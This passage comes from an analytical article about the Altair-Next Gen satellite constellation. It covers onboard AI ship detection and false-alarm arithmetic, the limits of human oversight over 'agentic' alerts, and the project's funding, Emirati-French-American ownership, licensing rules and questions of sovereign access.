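None of these remedies reliably reveals the ships the detector missed, because users are unlikely to ask for a picture of a ship they don't know about. To estimate how many it missed, engineers have to download a random sample of scenes that produced no alert and search them by other means. They could also use that sample as training data. Retraining in orbit, as on SpIRIT, requires fewer downloads, but people still need enough information to label the images correctly.

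| Problem | Remedy | Loft Orbital's plan |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't check the alert | image crop | yes, at first |
| The user doesn't know how certain the model was | confidence score | yes |
| Nobody can analyse the scene again | storage and later download | yes, storage time unpublished |
| Nobody notices missed events | random sample of scenes without alerts | none published |
| Engineers can't improve the model | downloaded images or retraining in orbit | none published |

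### False alarms among 10,000 ships

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an area of sea contains 10,000 ships, of which 10 are illicit. The detector catches 99% of the illicit ships and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alerts = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

false alerts = 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

Only 9% of the roughly 110 alerts that the coast guard receives are correct, because the detector flags 1% of innocent ships and there are 999 innocent ships for every illicit one. To make half of the alerts correct, the developers would have to reduce the share of innocent ships flagged to 0.1%.

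The detector is still useful. If an analyst needs three minutes to check a ship, checking all 10,000 takes 500 hours, while checking 110 takes five and a half hours. Lasserre accepts false alarms and describes the alerts as early warnings that show people where to look. He compares the detector to software that examines brain scans for signs of a stroke and moves the most likely cases to the front of a doctor's queue.

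But if all 110 alerts reached one analyst at once, the average wait for a check would be two hours and 45 minutes, more than twice the 74 minutes that onboard analysis saved in the earlier example. The coast guard would need several analysts, a good way to rank the alerts, or a second automatic check.

A larger fleet would produce more false alerts. Lasserre told Fernholz that real-time coverage of the whole Earth would take 50 to 100 satellites like YAM-9. If a fleet checked the same 10,000 ships forty times a day, and the errors on each pass were unrelated, it would produce about 4,000 false alerts a day. In practice, the same odd-looking ship would often cause the same error, so software could suppress repeat alerts about ships an analyst had already cleared.

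A second satellite could remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and looked only at the 110 flagged ships, it would confirm 9.8 of the illicit ships and wrongly confirm one of the others. This works only if the two satellites make different mistakes, which is more likely with radar and a camera than with two identical cameras. Running the same model twice on one picture can catch a computer error caused by radiation, but the model would normally repeat any mistake it made itself.

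These error rates are assumptions, and real ones vary with the weather, the size of the ships and the sensor. A customer comparing detectors in the store would need to know what share of illicit ships each one catches and how many false alerts it produces per day in the customer's area, not just a single accuracy figure such as 99%.

### What an "agentic" satellite would decide

AI developers call software "agentic" if it can pursue a goal by choosing and taking several steps on its own. The September release promises "agentic AI in space" and satellites that "analyse what they observe in orbit, think, act" before they deliver an alert. In practice, "think" means running models on the sensor data and planning what to do next, and "act" means pointing a sensor, directing another satellite or sending a message.

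The ship detector does one fixed task, so it isn't agentic on its own. It becomes part of an agentic system when software uses its result to order a sharper picture, compares that picture with the tracking data and decides whether to alert the coast guard.

| Decision | Evidence so far | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | operators gave YAM-9 written instructions | the customer or application developer sets the condition |
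| Which images to send first | part of Loft Orbital's plan | the user can request stored images |
| Where to point the satellite's own sensor | CogniSAT-6 avoided clouds in orbit | people set the goal in advance |
| Which other satellite should look | FAME flights, no published results | people set the goal in advance |
| Whether a scene meets the condition | detectors and YAM-9's model | an analyst can check the crop or full image |
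| Whether to alert a user, including a military one | part of Loft Orbital's plan | the user decides how to respond |

Lasserre told Kratos that a human will always set the condition for an alert. This is a safeguard when the condition is precise, such as a ship of a certain length without a tracking signal. But he gave Fernholz a looser example, in which a user asks the satellites to watch a border and report anything "suspicious". In that case the condition depends largely on what the model classifies as suspicious.

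People have less of a role in the steps that follow. When Loft Orbital announced the JPL flights, it promised to save time by "removing humans from the processing loop". It named wildfires and floods as uses, and a false alarm there might send a fire crew on an unnecessary trip. But Loft Orbital also offers its technology for defence, and Lasserre's examples include an alert that a submarine is leaving a harbour. If that alert were false, it could lead a navy to move its forces.

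In the companies' published plans, the satellite sends an alert about a threat and the customer decides how to respond. The customer could connect the alerts to software that responds automatically, and Lasserre mentions sending alerts to an operator's "system" as well as to a phone. No public rule appears to require an analyst to check a military alert first.

Loft Orbital tests models before they fly, but Lasserre thinks the industry needs outside standards too. He pointed to medical imaging, where the US Food and Drug Administration has a procedure for approving AI products, and said space arguably needs an equivalent. He expects users to check alerts against images for now, but thinks they may eventually rely on the alerts alone.

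## Who pays, who owns it and who controls it

The companies behind Altair-Next Gen have published little about who will fund the satellites, own them and send them commands. Customers who rely on the system's alerts will also depend on those parties.

### What the $1 billion stands for

So far, the public evidence shows only that companies intend to spend $1 billion on Altair-Next Gen. It doesn't show that investors have paid in that money or that anyone has signed a contract for that amount.

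Martin (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s Orbitworks plans $1 billion spend on satellite expansion*, reported that Orbitworks was still exploring funding options in April 2026, possibly including government bodies in Abu Dhabi and France. By September, Hoban described a $1 billion investment "in France" by a consortium under Marlan Space and Loft Orbital. Neither Hoban's release nor the announcement by BlackSky (2026) gives each investor's share or a payment schedule.

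Other reports describe a contract. *Loft Orbital signe un contrat pour la fabrication de satellites dotés d'IA* (Sommazi, 2026) reports that Loft Orbital signed a lucrative contract with Marlan Space to deploy about fifty satellites. SatNews' headline, *Loft Orbital and Marlan Space Award $1 Billion Contract* (2026), describes the two companies as awarding the contract together, which leaves unclear who would pay whom.

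The deal could include both an investment and a contract. If Marlan Space puts money into the French company that is to hold the satellites, and that company pays Loft Orbital for platforms and software, the same money would be an investment for Marlan and revenue for Loft. But the companies say only that they signed a "plan", which they haven't published.

It is also unclear what "in France" means, since Orbitworks builds and operates the satellites in Abu Dhabi. The phrase probably refers to the French holding company and to purchases from French suppliers. According to Gulf Industry, BlackSky is "investing in France" too, although its main role is to supply satellites. BlackSky hasn't published an amount.

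Most of the money will probably come from Abu Dhabi. According to the September release, the Emirati side contributes the "capital" and Europe contributes the supply chain and space heritage.

### What $20 million per satellite would cover

The cost per satellite depends on what the $1 billion includes.

| What the $1 billion covers | Average per satellite |
|---|---|
| all fifty satellites | $20 million |
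| only the forty after the first ten | $25 million |
| all fifty satellites and the $200 million factory | $16 million |

The factory is probably not included, because Martin lists it as money that Orbitworks had already invested.

An earlier deal suggests that $20 million is a realistic price. In January 2022 the Earth-observation company EarthDaily chose Loft Orbital to build, launch and operate a $150 million constellation, according to Contrary Research. ISS Tracker lists ten satellites, which works out to $15 million each, including launch and operation. Radar satellites and BlackSky's sharp cameras could cost more than the average, which would leave less for the others.

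The $1 billion would pay for only one generation of satellites. If each lasts eight years, Orbitworks would have to replace about six a year to keep fifty in orbit. At $20 million each, that would cost about $125 million a year, not counting staff, ground stations and the relay service. The companies have not explained who would pay for replacements.

### The owners

After IHC's purchase, the ownership of Orbitworks would look like this:

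- Royal Group, a conglomerate that belongs to Abu Dhabi's ruling family, holds a majority of IHC.
- IHC owns all of a company called International Tech Group.
- International Tech Group owns 80% of Marlan Holding, the parent of Marlan Space.
- Marlan Space owns a majority of Orbitworks.

The shares in Orbitworks and IHC come from *Loft Orbital forms joint venture with UAE-based firm to scale satellite production* (2024), and the rest from Gulf Industry's *IHC to acquire majority stake in Marlan Space*. If Marlan Space owns just over half of Orbitworks, IHC's indirect share of the profits would be just over 40%. IHC would still control Orbitworks, because it would own a majority of Marlan Space, which would own a majority of Orbitworks.

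Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan has a leading role in several of these organisations. He chairs IHC and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund ADIA, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi-based space company plans massive $1 billion satellite network* (2026), which describes Royal Group as his private office. He is also the national security adviser, so the person responsible for Emirati security policy would oversee the main owner of a system for selling surveillance to governments, including his own.

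IHC's purchase may bring in less new money than it seems to. Royal Group was already backing Marlan Space in May, according to Khaleej Times, so the sale may largely move the company from one part of the ruling family's holdings to another. The purchase would still help with funding, since IHC has promised Marlan Space access to its capital. Aletihad's *IHC to acquire 80% stake in Marlan Holding* (2026) reported that IHC had not disclosed the price and still needed regulatory approval.

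The companies have not published the name, shareholders or directors of the French company that is to hold the satellites. Registering it in France gives French courts and regulators authority over it, but its shareholders could all be Emirati.

The French state can gain some control over a company without owning much of it. It could take a "golden share", a single share with special veto rights, as it has in the defence company Thales. The economy ministry can also attach conditions when a foreign investor buys a French company in a sensitive field such as space. But that procedure applies mainly to takeovers, so it may not cover a company that investors set up from scratch.

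### The French state as a customer

The best-known customer is the French space agency, CNES. On 30 April 2026 Loft Orbital announced a multi-year contract with the agency, worth up to "tens of millions of euros", under the state investment programme France 2030. CNES signed on behalf of the ministries of defence, security and the environment, so the business includes military use from the start.

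France is probably buying capacity on Altair, although the headline of Via Satellite's *Loft to Build 10 EO Satellites for French Constellation* (2026) suggests that it is getting ten satellites of its own. The French constellation and Altair both have ten satellites with similar sensors, and both were to begin launching in the last quarter of 2026. Dudley also described the CNES deal as a sale of capacity on Altair.

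The price also suggests shared use. "Tens of millions" means less than €100 million, or under €10 million per satellite. EarthDaily's satellites cost more than that and carry fewer kinds of sensor. Martin, however, described the deal as an agreement to manufacture and launch satellites. He could have been loosely describing the same deal, since CNES can't use Altair until Orbitworks has built and launched it.

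If this is right, the same ten satellites give France "sovereign" access and serve as the sovereign constellation that the Emirati government sought when the partners founded Orbitworks.

Mohib told Martin that Orbitworks also had customers in the Emirates, but didn't name them. The company's website lists defence as one of its three areas of application. The consortium will need many more buyers, because even €99 million from CNES would cover little more than a tenth of the planned investment.

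France is also paying for a separate radar satellite project, DESIR, so it is not relying on Altair-Next Gen alone for radar images. Loft Orbital leads the project with Thales Alenia Space and the French branch of the drone maker Tekever. According to SatNews, the satellite should enter service in early 2029, and the government will then spend at least two years evaluating whether such a commercial consortium can meet its needs.

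### The case for calling it sovereign

The September release promises to serve the "sovereign needs" of customers. Vaujour said the CNES contract guaranteed "French sovereign access". For France, the argument behind these phrases can be set out in three steps:

1. A state needs satellite images that no other state or company can withhold.
2. France will have such images if a French company holds the satellites.
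3. Emirati money and manufacturing do not weaken France's position.

"Sovereign access" is a weaker promise than a sovereign capability, which lets a state point the satellite itself. A customer with a good contract has access but still depends on the operator to honour it.

### What happened to Ukraine in March 2025

The war in Ukraine provides the best recent evidence that states need such images. In early March 2025, after a public argument between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government portal for commercial satellite images. The American company Maxar, a major supplier of the portal, confirmed the suspension on 7 March. The United States resumed intelligence sharing a few days later, after talks between American and Ukrainian officials in Saudi Arabia.

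A political dispute cut off Ukraine's access to the images while it needed them to follow Russian troops and choose targets. The satellites were working normally, and the company that owned them had not decided to drop Ukraine.

The US government had paid for the images on the portal, and it withdrew Ukraine's access to them. It did not switch off Maxar's satellites or forbid all sales to Ukraine. A direct contract with Maxar would have protected Ukraine from the withdrawal, though perhaps not from a later order to the company.

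Ukraine also had other sources during the American pause. A Ukrainian charity had bought the use of a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE in 2022, and France continued to share intelligence. The episode therefore supports having several independent suppliers at least as much as owning satellites. France already operates its own military imaging satellites, so Altair-Next Gen would mainly give it more frequent observations.

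### How much depends on American companies

A French holding company would not make the system independent of the United States. Loft Orbital, which is based in San Francisco, also has a satellite integration and test facility in Colorado, according to Payload's *Loft Orbital Harnesses Desert Power with UAE Sat Venture*. The business site UAE Preferred presents Orbitworks as an Emirati-American company in *UAE-US Joint Venture Orbitworks’ $1B Satellite Network Expansion*.

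| What the system needs | American company | When the dependence matters |
|---|---|---|
| mission software and operating experience | Loft Orbital | throughout |
| sharpest optical images | BlackSky | at delivery, or throughout if BlackSky operates the satellites |
| relay for fast alerts | Viasat, if the consortium uses IDRS | throughout |
| onboard processors | Nvidia | when Orbitworks buys them |
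| launch | probably SpaceX for Altair-1 | until the satellite is in orbit |

The continuing links matter most because the US government could put pressure on a company that runs a relay or maintains software, even though it can't take back a processor already in orbit. Without the relay, alerts would again have to wait for a ground station.

BlackSky is hard to replace because it is the "exclusive provider" of very high-resolution optical satellites for the programme. It is based in Virginia and sells to US government agencies. Its third-quarter 2025 revenue of $19.6 million reflected a cut in its contract with the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *BlackSky Reports Third Quarter 2025 Results*. A company that depends this much on US government spending is unlikely to defy Washington. BlackSky is also winning more business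 abroad, including an eight-figure contract for a "sovereign" Gen-3 system announced in February, according to SatNews' *BlackSky Secures Eight-Figure International Contract for Sovereign Gen-3 Satellite Solution* (2026).

Mohib told Martin that Orbitworks chose American partners because Chinese suppliers would have made it harder to sell to American and European customers. The American parts therefore help the company win customers such as CNES, but they also give a third government some influence over the system.

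### Which licensing rules apply

French, American and Emirati rules could all apply to the same satellite, because they depend on different things, such as who operates it, where its owner is registered and where its parts come from.

A company under US jurisdiction needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to operate a private imaging satellite, even through a foreign subsidiary or affiliate. NOAA's 2020 rules define the operator as whoever has the final say over what a satellite records. BlackSky would therefore need a licence for satellites it ran itself, but probably not for those it sold to the French company and no longer controlled. Loft Orbital's position is less clear, because it is a partner in Orbitworks and supplies the software customers use to place orders.

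A licence can limit imaging. NOAA imposes few conditions if foreign companies already sell similar images. For more capable satellites, the US government can order the operator to stop or restrict imaging for national security or foreign policy reasons, a power known as shutter control. A separate American law restricts images of Israel. In 2020 NOAA set 40 centimetres as the smallest detail that licensed companies could show there. BlackSky's Gen-3 satellites can show details of 35 centimetres, so under that limit the company would have to make its pictures of Israel slightly coarser.

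France has comparable powers under its Space Operations Act of 2008. A French company needs state authorisation to have a satellite launched or to control one in orbit. The state also supervises companies in France that direct imaging satellites or receive their data. To protect national defence, foreign policy or international commitments, it can suspend imaging, delay delivery, reduce image sharpness or exclude certain areas. These powers give Paris authority over the holding company, and Paris could use them to restrict images that Abu Dhabi wants.

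Satellite operators in the Emirates need permits from the UAE Space Agency, a rule that would cover Orbitworks. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite has jurisdiction over it. The companies have not said whether France or the Emirates would register the fifty satellites.

France and the other EU countries require licenses to export dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, and many satellite parts fall into this category. American export rules can still apply to a part after it leaves the United States. They generally cover a satellite built abroad if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value, though the threshold is lower for some parts and destinations.

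France and the Emirates have needed American approval for a space deal before. In 2013 the Emirates ordered two reconnaissance satellites, called Falcon Eye, from Airbus and Thales Alenia Space. The satellites contained American components, and the order stalled until Washington agreed to their export in early 2014.

### If Paris and Abu Dhabi disagreed

The war in Sudan shows how French and Emirati interests could conflict. United Nations experts said in January 2024 that there were credible allegations that the Emirates had sent weapons through an airport in eastern Chad to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. The Emirates denies this. France supports the European Union's arms embargo on Sudan.

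Suppose French officials asked Altair to report every cargo plane that landed at that airport. The request would pass through the operations centre in Abu Dhabi, where the staff work for a company that IHC controls. They could refuse it or give it a low priority. An Emirati customer could also buy all the available time over the area. The United States did something similar in 2001, when it bought exclusive rights to images of Afghanistan from the commercial satellite Ikonos.

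The CNES contract gives France some protection. Magellium Artal, a French company, will run the ground system that processes data for government users, and Loft Orbital says this will help guarantee those users' control of the "data chain". But the system only handles pictures after a satellite has taken them, so it can't control where the satellite points.

Onboard analysis also creates a risk that users could lose part of the service without noticing. When the United States suspended the Ukrainian accounts, the users knew at once that they had lost access. With an alert service, someone who controls the software could make the detector ignore one airport while everything else appeared to work. The French officials would receive no alert and might conclude that no plane had landed. They could discover the problem by regularly downloading full images of the airport, as long as the operator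 took them.

French law would let the French government respond by ordering the holding company to act. But the holding company would need Orbitworks to carry out the order, and a court case could take months. France would be safer with a second control centre on its own territory, French-held encryption keys for the command link and a contractual right to take over the satellites. The companies haven't announced any of these measures.

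Emirati control could therefore make a difference, because the Emirati side would also own most of the operating company and host the control room. Funding alone might matter little, since a lender or minority investor may have no say in daily operations. A manufacturer likewise has little influence over a satellite it has already delivered.

### Who could see a customer's orders and alerts

The companies have not published rules on who may see a customer's orders, images or alerts, but the system's design suggests who could see them.

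The people who point the satellites work in Abu Dhabi, and their job shows them which places a customer watches. Loft Orbital's staff might also see the orders in Cockpit. The relay company could record when a satellite sent a message and the message's length, but encryption could hide the content. If a customer subscribed to someone else's alert feed, the feed's provider would see the same alerts and might learn who had subscribed.

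French government users have the clearest arrangement because Magellium Artal will process their data on dedicated infrastructure. No equivalent for other customers appears to be public. Keeping programs separate on board protects customers from one another, but not necessarily from the operator.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant or other legal order can require American providers of communications and computing services to hand over data they store abroad. The law might cover Cockpit, depending on how a court classified Loft Orbital's service and which of its companies held the data.

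### The backers' reply

Supporters can reply that complete independence is too expensive and that sharing gives each country more than it could afford alone. For less than €100 million, France would get regular use of ten satellites that would cost about $200 million at the planned average price. A wholly French fleet of fifty would cost France the full $1 billion, and the satellites would spend much of their time over places that French ministries don't need to watch.

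Supporters also point to Europe's rocket industry. MaiaSpace would launch satellites once its service is commercially available, and it has agreed to begin launches for the satellite operator Eutelsat in 2027, according to Milbank's *January 2026 Space Business Review* (2026). It could carry some of the later satellites, but at least some of the nine due in 2027 will probably need another rocket. A European launcher would remove one dependence on the United States, though that dependence matters only until the satellites reach orbit.

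Both countries would also keep skills. Mohib said the programme would turn the Emirates "from a buyer to a seller of satellite services" and leave it with engineers and suppliers after the launches. Loft Orbital employs about a hundred people in Toulouse, according to Sommazi. These are industrial benefits, but the engineers in Toulouse would give France control over the satellites only if they could also command them.

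The backers' best argument is that both sides would lose a lot in a dispute. If Orbitworks withheld images from its first European government customer, other governments would hesitate to sign up, and IHC's investment would lose value. France has a military base in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates ordered 80 French Rafale fighter jets in 2021, so neither government would lightly risk the relationship over a dispute about an airport in Chad.

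This makes a cut-off unlikely in ordinary times. But states want sovereign systems mainly for crises, when commercial interests count for less. American satellite companies also had good reasons to keep supplying Ukraine in March 2025, but the US government suspended Ukraine's accounts.
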